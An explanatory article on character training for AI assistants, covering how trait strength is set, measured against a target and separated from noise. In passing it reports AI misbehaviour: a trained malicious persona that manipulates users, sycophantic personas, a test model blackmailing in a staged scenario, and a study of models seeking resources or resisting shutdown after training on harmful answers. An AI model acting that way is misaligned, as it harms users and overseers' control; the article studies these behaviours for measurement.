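# Telling intended trait strengthening from runaway exaggeration in character training

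## What character training does and what it means to overshoot

Character training is the part of a language model's training that gives an AI assistant its personality, such as how warm, curious, blunt or funny it is. During pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any document in almost any voice. Developers then train it further, including through character training, so that it answers as one particular assistant. Anthropic added a stage called character training to its Claude models with Claude 3, and *Claude's Character* (Anthropic, 2024) describes the goal as richer traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

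Character training is meant to strengthen a trait, so finding the trait stronger afterwards is weak evidence that the training went as intended. If a developer trains an assistant to be funnier and it then makes more jokes, that result is equally consistent with training that worked and training that went too far and produced an assistant that jokes at everything. To tell which happened, the developer has to know how funny the assistant should have become, and in which conversations, and then measure how funny it is in different conversations.

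Companies publish little about how they do character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open implementation in *Open Character Training* (2025), with code, data and trained models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes another pipeline, which trains a model on synthetic documents and example answers, then rewards it when a separate model finds its answers consistent with a written set of rules. Even so, in the lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert, who co-wrote *Open Character Training*, describes the subject as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

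### The Open Character Training recipe

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open-weights models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) into eleven personas each, from humorous and loving to remorseful, sycophantic and deliberately malicious. The training mostly changed the models' manner. Asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model refused in one flat sentence, the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one used imagery of rivers carving stone. Outside the malicious persona, the models mostly kept their skills, at least on the five standard benchmarks the researchers ran, although Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell by about seven points under both of the benign personas they tested.

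The recipe starts with a constitution, here a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. Under its constitution, the humorous assistant looks for openings for appropriate humour, uses playful analogies "frequently" and subverts expectations "occasionally". One statement calls for levity even in serious or complex discussions, while others call for sensitivity and attention to context. The list doesn't specify an amount of humour or what the assistant should do when a user describes a parent's cancer diagnosis. Other personas are meant to be exaggerated. The sarcastic constitution includes "exaggeratedly sarcastic answers" to obvious questions, and the remorseful assistant apologises constantly, even for things it did not cause. Someone who saw either assistant's responses without reading its constitution might well conclude that training had gone wrong.

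The next step, distillation, transfers behaviour from a teacher model to the student, the model in training. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and answers in character. The researchers also write the opening of its private reasoning so that it considers its traits before each reply. The student answers the same prompts with no instructions. About 500 of the prompts relate to the constitution, and the rest come from LIMA, a general-purpose collection. The teacher therefore answers everyday requests in character too, which affects where the trait later appears.

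Direct preference optimization, or DPO, then trains the student on pairs of answers, one to favour and one to disfavour. For each pair it reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where x is the prompt, y_c the teacher's in-character answer, y_r the student's plain answer, π the model in training, π₀ a copy from before training, σ the logistic function and β a constant (0.1 here). The bracket measures how far training has shifted the model's odds towards the in-character answer. As the bracket grows the loss keeps falling. Each further step earns less, but no step earns nothing.

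These pairs reward the trait without specifying how strong it should become. They all rank an in-character answer above a plain one, but never a lightly funny answer above a relentlessly funny one. Maiya and colleagues limit the change with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a term that pulls the student towards the teacher's actual wording. But both are general-purpose stabilisers, and neither specifies how much humour anyone wanted. In practice, the student's humour probably depends a good deal on how funny GLM 4.5 Air happened to be under that system prompt.

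Both training stages use LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model and trained while its original weights stay fixed. Each adapter is therefore a compact record of the change made by training. The researchers merge the distillation and introspection adapters to produce the released personas.

Introspection is the last stage, and the one that makes overshooting hard to define. It uses supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler than DPO and raises the probability the model gives to example text. Unusually, the distilled student writes the examples itself. It writes 10,000 self-reflections, 1,000 for each of ten prompts, such as a request for a long biography of itself or a letter to an earlier version. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The student then trains once on all 12,000 transcripts, which total roughly 8 million tokens.

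Maiya and colleagues want the student to learn finer details of its character "beyond" the constitution by generating them itself. The nonchalant Llama model, for instance, generated the claim that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Nobody asked for that detail, but the stage is meant to produce details like it. A developer who uses this method therefore cannot treat every habit missing from the constitution as a fault.

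The published before-and-after examples show how unclear this distinction can be. When asked for a haiku, the humorous Llama model wrote about snowflakes after distillation, but after introspection it compared its thoughts to popcorn. Introspection seems to have extended the humour to a request where it had been missing. The flourishing model, which its constitution describes as candid about hard truths, came out of introspection more inclined to soften its direct answers with phrases like "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing". The constitution does not settle whether this is a finer detail of a caring character or a new tic that blunts the candour. Introspection does not always strengthen a trait's expression either. In the one sycophantic example, the fully trained model gushes less than the distilled one. These are all single samples, so they can illustrate the problem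 but not measure it.

Self-written transcripts can also create a feedback loop. If distillation leaves the student with a favourite joke, the joke can appear in the transcripts, and the student then trains on it again. A round is one cycle in which a model generates data and then trains on it, and the published recipe runs one. But Maiya and colleagues did see drift within single conversations. When they let the two copies talk for more than ten turns, the text more often became too esoteric to understand. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a later analysis of the same pipeline, reports that introspection further changes both the trained trait and traits outside the constitution. Why introspection works is unsettled. Maiya and colleagues only speculate about the mechanism, for models below 10 billion parameters, and *A list of research directions in character training* treats the relative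 importance of self-reflection and self-conversation as an open question.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether a persona survives instructions to drop it, which traits a model prefers to express and how coherent its answers are. For preferences and coherence, they used a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' responses. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also been the teacher, and they concede that such evaluation may introduce bias and circularity. None of these tests compares a trait's strength with the strength intended.

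### How Anthropic describes its own method

The method in Anthropic's 2024 account is similar, but Claude carries out more of the steps and no human feedback is used. Researchers write a list of traits. Claude generates user messages relevant to a trait, writes several answers to each with the traits provided, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the traits. A preference model trained to predict such rankings then supplies the training signal.

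In Anthropic's character training, Claude ranks in-character answers against one another, so a strained joke can in principle lose to an apt one, whereas the DPO pairs in Open Character Training only compare an answer that shows the character with one that doesn't. This difference could matter for overshoot, but whether strained jokes do lose depends on the wording of the trait and the ranking model's preferences, and Anthropic has not disclosed enough for outsiders to check. Anthropic does set a limit in principle, saying it wants to "nudge" general behaviour towards the traits and does not want Claude to treat them as rules without exceptions. To stay within that limit, it relies on human researchers who closely check how each trait changes the model. Maiya and colleagues also revised their constitutions after looking at early models. In both cases, as far as the published accounts go,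 people judged how much was enough by reading the outputs.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a long prose constitution that explains its reasons. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that the document has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens. Claude uses it to construct several kinds of training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic argues that publishing the text lets outsiders tell intended behaviour from unintended. Readers can learn from it that warmth is intended, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a given model is too warm.

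*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account. It describes training on model-written documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs that behave well, followed by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The paper focuses on harmful behaviour rather than charm, and reports that a well-built set of these documents and stories cut a test model's rate of blackmail in a staged scenario from 65% to 19%. The reasoning is similar to that behind introspection, though. The researchers hoped that a clear picture of Claude's character would let training on some of its characteristics bring out the rest, and many of the stories were unrelated to blackmail. Training that spreads usefully beyond its examples can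 also spread in unwanted ways, and Kutasov and colleagues include careful monitoring for "unexpected generalization" in their standard process.

### Target, overshoot and runaway exaggeration

A target is the strength, settings and form of a trait that the developer wants, stated before training. A developer who decides what counts as enough only after seeing the result can approve almost anything. *Opening the black box of character training* (Lambert, 2025) concludes that a character is easy to imprint and that the hard part is getting data that matches the developer's intentions. Without a stated target, the developer has nothing definite to match the data against.

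Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be warmly humorous. On a scale of trait intensity from 0 (no humour) to 100 (every line is meant to be funny), the assistant averages 30 in everyday conversation before training, and the developer wants 60. When a user is grieving or in danger, the developer wants a much lower level, say 5. The developer also wants the jokes to build on what the user has said.

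Overshoot means expressing the trait beyond its target, whether in strength, range of settings or form. Strength is the obvious case. If the target for the everyday average is 60 and the result is 80, the assistant is 20 points funnier than planned. A developer who had asked for 80 would consider the same result a success, while one who wanted something like the sarcastic persona at full strength would consider it a shortfall.

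An average score can hide overshoot in range. Suppose the trained assistant scores the intended 60 in everyday conversation, but also scores 60 when someone writes that their father died this morning, where it should score about 0. If one conversation in twenty is like the second, the overall average will be 60 instead of about 57. Few people would notice a three-point difference, even though the assistant is making jokes to people who are grieving.

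A trait overshoots in form when it becomes a caricature, a character reduced to a few exaggerated and easily recognised features. The assistant might average 60 and stay serious at the right moments, but get there by opening every reply with a pun and closing it with a quip about being a computer program. Maiya and colleagues saw a related effect in their malicious persona. The distilled model manipulated users more subtly than the fully trained one but slipped back into ordinary helpfulness more often, and they suggest that subtlety and robustness may trade off. If that holds for more pleasant traits, a developer who trains until the humour never lapses may end up with cruder humour.

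Runaway exaggeration is overshoot that keeps growing as training continues, so no single score can establish it, however high. Suppose the developer repeats the introspection stage, with the assistant writing new training data in each round. In one case, the everyday average goes from 30 to 48, 66, 69 and then 70. The assistant has overshot by ten points and nearly stopped rising, and the developer can decide whether ten points matter. In another case, the average goes from 30 to 48, 66 and then 84, with no sign of slowing. Both assistants score 66 after the second round, and only later rounds show the difference between them.

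## Graded scales that tie trait strength to a target

A before-and-after comparison shows which of two models is funnier, but not how funny either is. Suppose a judge model compares the trained assistant with the original on a thousand prompts and picks the trained one as funnier on 950. An assistant that moved from 30 to 48, 60 or 95 on the humour scale could produce that result. The win rate would probably keep rising with the humour score, so a developer who measures success by it will always prefer the assistant that jokes more.

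To find out whether the assistant reached 60, the developer needs a scale with described levels, so that two people who read the same response give it roughly the same score. The developer then subtracts the previously recorded target from the achieved score. An assistant that went from 30 to 48 is funnier than before, but its result is −12 because it is still 12 points below the target.

### A scale for the humorous assistant

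An anchored rubric is a scoring guide that ties levels of a scale to descriptions and example responses. Here is part of one for the warmly humorous assistant, whose everyday target is 60. In the example, a user has killed three basil plants and asks how to keep the fourth alive.

| Level | Description | Sample response |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | One light touch. Without it the reply would read much the same. | "Basil usually dies from too much water or too little light. Use your sunniest windowsill, and water only when the top of the soil feels dry. Pinch off the tips every week or so. Number four has decent odds." |
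| 60 | Jokes in up to half of the sentences. The advice is complete and easy to find. | "Three plants in, you have at least ruled out three methods. The likeliest culprit is water, so let the top of the soil dry out first. Use your sunniest windowsill and pinch off the tips weekly. Don't tell it about the others." |
| 90 | Nearly every sentence is a joke, and the reader has to dig for the advice. | "The Basil Reaper returns! Somewhere a pesto factory has your photo on the wall. It's a herb, not a submarine, so ease off the water. And open the curtains, Count Dracula, the poor thing eats sunlight!" |

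The samples probably guide the judge more than the descriptions do. "Nearly every sentence" means something different in a four-sentence reply than in a page of tax advice, so a usable rubric would need samples for several kinds of request. The descriptions also leave out whether the jokes are any good. An assistant that used the same two canned puns in every reply could score 60. Penalizing the puns on this scale would force the judge to weigh staleness against frequency in a single number, so it is cleaner to score form separately.

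The target also needs a tolerance band, the range of results that the developer will accept as a hit. A band from 55 to 65 for the everyday average, for example, would be too narrow for judging single responses. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write system prompts meant to produce a trait at each level from 1 to 10, and three people scored a sample of 60 prompts. Their scores differed from the intended level by about one point on average, or roughly ten points on a scale of 100. They were rating instructions rather than replies, and one of them was an author of the study, so judging humour in an actual response may well be harder. An average over several hundred responses can support a finer judgment, provided that the judges' errors aren't all in the same direction. The number of responses needed depends on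 measurement noise.

### Asking a model for a level

The easiest way to get a trait at a particular strength is to ask for it. *SAC* (Specific Attribute Control; Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using sixteen traits from an established personality inventory. It scores intensity from 1 to 5 as the mean of five dimensions: how often the behaviour occurs, how deep the feeling and thought behind it go, how readily a situation triggers it, how much effort goes into it, and how willing the model is. The prompt names the wanted level and lists adjectives for each level. For warmth, level 1 includes "mildly warm", level 3 "genuinely supportive" and level 5 "overwhelmingly supportive".

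Scoring humour separately on the five dimensions is useful because assistants that joke in very different ways can have the same mean score. An assistant that jokes at every opportunity but puts little into the jokes might score 5 for frequency, 1 for depth, 5 for threshold, 1 for effort and 3 for willingness. Its mean is 3, the same as for an assistant that is moderate in every respect. A developer would want to see all five scores, especially threshold, because an assistant that needs very little prompting to joke is more likely to do so when a user is grieving.

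Chittem and colleagues set one trait at a time to level 1, 3 or 5 and measured all sixteen traits each time, so each model answered 11,520 questions. They reported each score as a shift from the model's unprompted baseline. As intended, most traits fell well below baseline at level 1, stayed close to it at level 3 and rose clearly above it at level 5. But the study doesn't report how far scores were from the requested level, so it establishes the order of the levels but not whether they are accurate.

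The SAC result is also weak evidence about behaviour. The prompt tells the model to operate at level 5 for warmth, then asks something like how often it cheers people up, with five possible answers from "never" to "all the time". A model can do well on this by repeating the number it was given. The test also could not detect a loss of coherence, because the models only chose ratings and did not write replies. It therefore shows that SAC controls how a model describes itself while the prompt is present. It does not show whether a model set to 3 writes replies that a reader would rate at 3, and Chittem and colleagues concede that self-reports may miss deeper tendencies.

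Models follow finer-grained requests poorly. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B instructions such as "You are 70% Extraverted" and computed the achieved percentage from the models' answers to a Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. Averaged over eight trait poles, the results missed the requested percentage by 15 to 24 points, depending on the model and the prompting method. The worst result is little better than that of a model that ignores the requests and always lands on 50, which would miss by 25 points on average if the requests were spread evenly between 0 and 100.

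Chen and Pan had more success with training. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning usually settles at one extreme of a trait, so they saved a LoRA adapter after every training update and used the one that scored closest to the requested level. This reduced the average miss to 10.2 points, and blending several saved adapters with learned weights reduced it to 6.8. These are still questionnaire scores. But if humour behaves the same way, a training run that ends at 95 may well have passed through 60, and a developer who measures only the final model would miss this.

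### Dose-response curves

*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what the humour example needs. It uses activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal states while it generates text. The strength setting for steering has no behavioural meaning of its own. To get sycophancy of 40 out of 100, the method needed a setting of 0.38 on Llama 3.1 8B, 1.11 on Qwen3 8B and 0.30 on Gemma 3 4B.

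Their solution borrows from pharmacology, where a dose-response curve relates the amount of a drug to the size of its effect. They trained a small network, the controller, to push each model's internal states towards seven traits, including humour, without changing the model's weights. They then ran the controller at thirteen strengths, from 0 to 3, and collected ten answers to each of ten calibration questions per trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence.

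Raw averages can dip where they ought to rise, so Jin and colleagues fitted the curve with isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of values that never decreases. Suppose that strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 give humour scores of 20, 44, 40 and 70. The fit replaces the 44 and the 40 with their average, so the curve runs 20, 42, 42, 70. To serve a request r, the method selects the smallest strength whose fitted score reaches it:

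$$u^{*}(r) = \inf\{u : \hat{s}(u) \ge r\}$$

Here u is the strength and ŝ(u) is the fitted score at that strength. A requested score of 56 is halfway between the fitted scores of 42 and 70, so the method picks a strength of 1.75. If a requested score is outside the curve's range, the method marks it unreachable instead of extrapolating.

Jin and colleagues then fixed the chosen strengths and generated answers to ten questions not used in the fit. The average scores for humour were as follows.

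| Model | Asked for 20 | Asked for 40 | Asked for 60 | Asked for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 34 | 64 | 79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21 | 38 | 63 | unreachable |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 40 | 53 | 82 |

If any result from 55 to 65 counts as hitting the target of 60, Llama and Qwen hit it and Gemma falls just short. Across all seven traits, the average miss was 6.1 points on Llama, 6.2 on Qwen and 4.7 on Gemma. These averages cover only the requests that the curve could reach, which were 22 of 28 on Llama, 20 on Qwen and 14 on Gemma, so Gemma's better average leaves out half of its requests. Some individual misses were large, such as the 61 produced by a request for 80 on Qwen's tendency to make things up.

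Coherence failed at the top of the range. Jin and colleagues set a minimum coherence score of 75. For humour, every setting up to a request of 60 scored between 80 and 88, but at 80, Llama's coherence fell to 68 and Gemma's to 72. Llama's humour at that setting was within a point of the request, so a developer who looked only at the trait score would have called it the most accurate result in its row. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar drop when steering the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each trait had a best steering strength, and performance degraded beyond it. The coherence score in *Persona Dosing* is also fairly lenient, since it measures whether an answer is intelligible, which tiresome jokes usually are.

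This method controls a trait while the model is running, without changing the model permanently. For character training, the more useful part is the procedure, which measures the response at several strengths, fits a curve and checks it on new questions. The number of training steps could serve as the strength. But the curve goes out of date. After Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen controller further, the strength needed for a sycophancy level of 60 dropped from 1.49 to 0.87. They didn't measure how far off the old setting would have been on the new controller, but a developer who retrains an assistant should assume that the old curve no longer holds.

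### Changing strength in the weights

*Persona Cartography* (2026) moves the strength setting into the model's weights. The researchers used a modified version of the Open Character Training recipe to train separate LoRA adapters that raise or lower each of the Big Five traits. Since an adapter holds only the change from training, a user can multiply that change:

$$W = W_0 + s\,\Delta W$$

The model's weights are W₀ + sΔW, where W₀ is the original weights, ΔW is the change stored in the adapter, and s is a number the user picks. Setting s to 1 gives the trained model, 0.5 applies half the change, 0 restores the original, and −1 reverses the change. An adapter for high neuroticism made the model calmer when s was −1. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each trait moved "largely monotonically with scale", so a larger s nearly always produced more of the trait.

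If an assistant's everyday humour averaged 80 instead of 60, its developer could try running the humour adapter at s = 0.7 before retraining anything. But s = 0.7 doesn't mean 70% of the humour, and *Persona Cartography* sets no target score, so it can't report how far a result misses one. It demonstrates control over the direction and rough amount of change. To aim at 60, the developer would still have to measure humour at several multipliers and fit a curve, as Jin and colleagues did for steering.

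Too large a multiplier damages the model. When the researchers ran five adapters at once on Llama 3.1 8B, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, mostly held up until the multipliers summed to about 2, and was much more likely to fall beyond that. The damage was smaller in larger models. In one example, from a model trained only on text from before 1930, advice on resisting a distraction grew steadily more peevish as the researchers turned up an adapter for low conscientiousness, until at s = 2 the entire answer was "by not going back", which is hard to place on a scale of conscientiousness.

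A developer can also put the target into the training signal itself, which none of the methods so far does for ordinary preference training. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, start with a requested Big Five profile, each trait between 0 and 100, and a model that already takes such profiles as input. It writes five candidate replies, and a judge model rates how natural each one is and estimates the profile it expresses. The reward for a reply y is

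$$r(y) = \nu(y) - \lambda\, d(y)$$

where ν is naturalness, d the typical distance (root mean square) between the estimated and requested profiles, and λ a weight, set to 1. The best and worst candidates then become a pair for DPO, the same preference training that Maiya and colleagues used.

This reward penalizes overshooting by 20 points as much as undershooting by 20. When the target is 60, a reply at 62 would score higher than an equally natural one at 90. The Open Character Training pairs don't include this comparison. The protection against exaggeration is incomplete because the reward adds naturalness and accuracy together, so high naturalness can outweigh a miss. A reply with naturalness of 90 that misses the target by 20 points scores 70, which is higher than the score of a reply with naturalness of 60 that hits the target exactly.

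On questionnaires kept out of training, the scores were in almost exactly the same order as the requested levels, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but they typically missed those levels by 8.9 to 12.4 points. A model can score higher with each increase in the request and still be ten points off at every level. Cho and colleagues also tested whole conversations, but there the evaluators only picked which of two agents showed more of a trait, a comparison that cannot reveal overshoot.

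### What an average score can hide

Even within everyday conversation, an average can hide a few extreme replies. If ninety replies score 57 and ten score 87, the average is 60, but one user in ten gets something close to the Basil Reaper. Jin and colleagues note that their own method targets the average score and doesn't guarantee the score of any single answer. In one of their samples, a Llama model answers a user who believes that smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom. When the requested sycophancy score was 40, 60 and 80, the model's answers scored 83, 86 and 84, although the averages over all the test questions were 38, 61 and 78. Jin and colleagues chose their samples for readability, so the samples don't show how often single answers miss the target like this.

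The developer can fix this by setting a separate target for the tail. Along with the everyday average between 55 and 65, they might require in advance that no more than one reply in fifty score above 80.

Judges cause a different problem. A judge model may rank responses sensibly and still put all of them at the wrong level. Cho and colleagues had both people and language models rate the naturalness of dialogues on a scale of 100, for five methods applied to the same Llama model. For dialogues produced by prompting, people gave an average of 74 and the models 39. For activation steering, people gave 20 and the models 3. The models came in below the people for every method, by 18 to 39 points, and yet the two rankings differed only in which method came first and which second. (The people rated a smaller set of dialogues, which might explain a little of the gap but surely not most of it.)

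*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports the same problem with two judge models that scored how well dialogue systems adapted to users' personalities. The judges gave different absolute scores but closely agreed on which traits benefited from adaptation, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88 for the two comparisons. The researchers therefore interpreted only the differences between conditions. That was sensible for their question, but a developer with a target can't do the same, because a target is an absolute level. If the judge scores humour ten points too high, an assistant whose true level is 50 will appear to meet a target of 60.

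To anchor the scores, the developer can put the basil replies into the judge's instructions and mix other responses that people have already scored in with the new ones. If the judge gives 70 to responses that people scored at 60, the developer can correct for the difference. A developer who replaces the judge halfway through a project has to repeat this check, or the target will shift unintentionally. Agreement between judge models isn't enough, because several models can share a bias. *Persona Cartography* calibrated its judge against a panel validated by people, which is the right sort of check, although a judge calibrated for extraversion still needs checking for humour.

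### Ceilings and the logit transform

The choice of questionnaire limits how large an increase in a trait can be measured, because a score can't rise above the top of the scale. On the five-point personality questionnaire that Chittem and colleagues used before building SAC, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.9 for warmth with no instructions. Training could have raised that score by at most 0.1, however much it changed the model's replies. On the SAC questions, the same model's unprompted warmth was 3.2, which leaves room for an increase of 1.8.

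A model's starting score can also distort comparisons on symmetrical scales. The judge in *Persona Cartography* scored traits from −4 to 4, and the original Llama model already scored 2 for openness, which left two points of room above and six below. An adapter that lowered openness would therefore look stronger than an equally powerful one that raised it.

A partial remedy is to convert scores before comparing changes. Divide the score by 100 to get a fraction q, then take

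$$\text{logit}(q) = \ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the score's distance from the bottom of the scale divided by its distance from the top. Near either end, small changes in q produce large changes in the logit. Going from 50 to 55 adds 0.20, while going from 90 to 95 adds 0.75. If an assistant's score rises in equal logit steps and the first step takes it from 30 to 60, the next two take it to 84 and then to about 95. Its gains on the raw scale are 30, 24 and 11, so a ceiling can make steady growth over successive rounds look like saturation.

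The transform assumes that the scale is compressed equally at both ends and in this particular shape, but nobody has shown that a humour rubric behaves like that. It is also undefined at exactly 0 and 100, so the analyst must trim those scores, and it magnifies small judging errors near the ends. If a judge gives 98 to everything above a certain level, no formula can recover the differences between those responses from their scores. In that case, it's better to write new anchors for the top of the scale, or to show the judge two extreme responses side by side and ask which is more extreme. The target should stay in ordinary points, since the sample responses are attached to those.

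### Who sets the target

The developer has to choose the target of 60, because measurements can't determine what it should be. In these studies, researchers requested levels on a fixed grid or drew them at random, which is fine for testing a control because any level will do. None of them examined how funny or warm an assistant should be.

If the constitution names a trait but not how strong it should be, the strength depends on the teacher model, the training pairs and when training stops. An evaluator can measure the result and report, for example, an average humour score of 74 in everyday use, with 15% of replies above 85. But calling that overshoot would be the evaluator's opinion about how humorous the model should be. A judge model that only decides whether a reply fits the trait is little help, because a reply scoring 90 fits "humorous" at least as well as one scoring 60.

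A developer in this position can still try to recover a target from the text, but only before anyone sees the trained model's output. The developer can give several people the constitution and a set of sample replies ranging from 0 to 90, and ask each person which reply the constitution calls for. If the answers cluster around 60, that is a defensible target, and their spread suggests a width for the band. Answers for Open Character Training's humorous constitution might range from 50 to 90. In that case the document contains no target to recover, and the constitution's owner has to pick a level and attach the sample replies to it.

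## Separating a real shift from measurement noise

Suppose the humorous assistant averages 62 in everyday conversation, inside its band of 55 to 65. The developer retrains it on some new examples, and the average rises to 66. The assistant may have become funnier and left its band, or it may be as funny as before and have scored higher by chance, because a language model picks its words partly at random and writes different jokes each time it gets the same question about basil. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, two test scores for the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

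In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checks the instrument the way a laboratory checks a scale, by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight. The study measures safety dispositions, such as whether a model accepts being shut down, in two small open-weights models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so its method applies to character traits more readily than its numbers do.

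The main test measures self-interest by checking whether a model declines options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. It has 30 questions, each in six wordings. A second model, the classifier, sorts the replies, and a reply counts as aligned only if it clearly declines. The score is the percentage of aligned replies. This score is cruder than an intensity rubric, but the same kinds of noise affect both.

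### The null test

Each version of a model answers every question twice, and Kaplan compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

This works with any judge, because a judge that adds 20 points to every humour score adds them to both sets. Passing the null test therefore doesn't show that a judge is any good, since even one that gave every reply a 60 would pass.

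The test also misses other sources of noise. Kaplan's readings of the unmodified Qwen model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and a second training run on the same data produces a slightly different model. A developer needs at least two runs to claim that a recipe makes assistants funnier, and not just that one run did.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) added a second null comparison, using a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Any difference in this comparison points to a fault in the experiment, and it exposed two faults during development. A natural equivalent for character training would be to run the trait adapter through the whole pipeline with its multiplier set to zero.

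### Why six wordings are not six questions

Asking each question in several wordings is sensible. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that three equivalent wordings of the same personality questions gave one model significantly different scores. But answers to six wordings of one question tend to be similar, so they provide less information than answers to six different questions.

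Say the developer tested the old and new assistants on 30 everyday questions in six wordings each. For each question, they average the six scores and subtract the old average from the new one. The 30 differences have a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 15. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the mean, is

$$SE = \frac{15}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 2.7$$

The 95% interval for the rise from 62 to 66 extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 4, from about −1.4 to 9.4. It includes zero, so the rise could easily be noise.

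Suppose the developer treats the 180 wordings as 180 independent questions. If all six wordings of a question always shifted by the same amount, the standard deviation would still be 15, but the calculation would divide it by √180. The interval would narrow to 1.8–6.2, and the rise would look real even though the extra wordings added no information.

Real wordings overlap only partly. With m wordings per question and a correlation of ρ between their differences, the true variance of the mean is larger than the naive calculation suggests by a factor called the design effect:

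$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With six wordings and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 3, and the developer's naive interval would run from 0.9 to 7.1, which still wrongly excludes zero. Kaplan measured design effects of 0.9 to 3.0 on self-interest. Kaplan avoids this error by drawing whole questions at random, with all their wordings, recalculating the shift 10,000 times, and taking the interval from the spread of the results.

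A trait may have shifted even if the interval includes zero. For each comparison, Kaplan reports the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the humour example, that is 7.7 points. To detect a 4-point rise that reliably, the developer would need about 110 questions.

Kaplan also bounds any undetected change, using the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90% interval. The developer's 90% interval runs from −0.5 to 8.5, so they can claim only that humour changed by no more than 8.5 points. That is a loose bound when the whole band is 10 points wide. Even a rise that is certainly real may not be overshoot. The developer could conclude that humour had overshot only if the entire interval around the new average of 66 lay above 65.

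Asking more questions improves precision more than using a better judge would, at least in these studies. The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

### Known doses, and the effect of reasoning

A measure that always gives zero would pass the null test, so Kaplan also created shifts on purpose. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers, but the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Kaplan compared each model with one trained only on the correct answers, so that the difference reflects the harmful answers rather than the training itself.

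Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the user can switch this off. The table gives the fall in aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

The first reasoning-off result, 4.7, has an interval that includes zero, but the trend after it is clear. With reasoning on, the same weights looked unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful. Any undetected shift at 75% was at most about 3 points, so a weak test alone doesn't explain the lack of a visible effect. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, behaved more like Qwen with reasoning off, falling by 19 points at 75% and 31 at 100%.

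Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a separate experiment with 75% harmful data, the fall was 21 points without reasoning but only 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, and most of those runs stopped before the reasoning was finished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the fall was 15 points, compared with 23 points with neither dots nor reasoning, but it is uncertain whether such filler hides any of the shift.

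At 75%, the classifier found the reasoning aligned about as often as the answers, so the model doesn't seem to have been scheming in its reasoning and then answering politely. Kaplan suggests that training on plain answers may mostly change how the model answers directly, or that reasoning restores the influence of its original safety training. Reasoning also pushes every version's score towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences, but that can't account for a gap of 30 points.

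Studies of traits related to humour and warmth have mostly found little change when reasoning is switched on or off. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, compared the two modes in 11 models, measuring "warm restraint", which includes knowing when not to give advice. The pooled change was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.57. *JaleesBench* (2026), which scores assistants as spiritual company, found changes of at most 0.05 in three models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that overall agreement between five models on moral verdicts was almost identical with reasoning on and off.

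But none of these studies compared a model before and after training on a new trait. A developer who trains a character on plain answers could still see a gap like Kaplan's. The assistant might seem pleasantly funny in tests, then joke constantly when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. It is safest to test every setting that users will get and to report the setting with each score.

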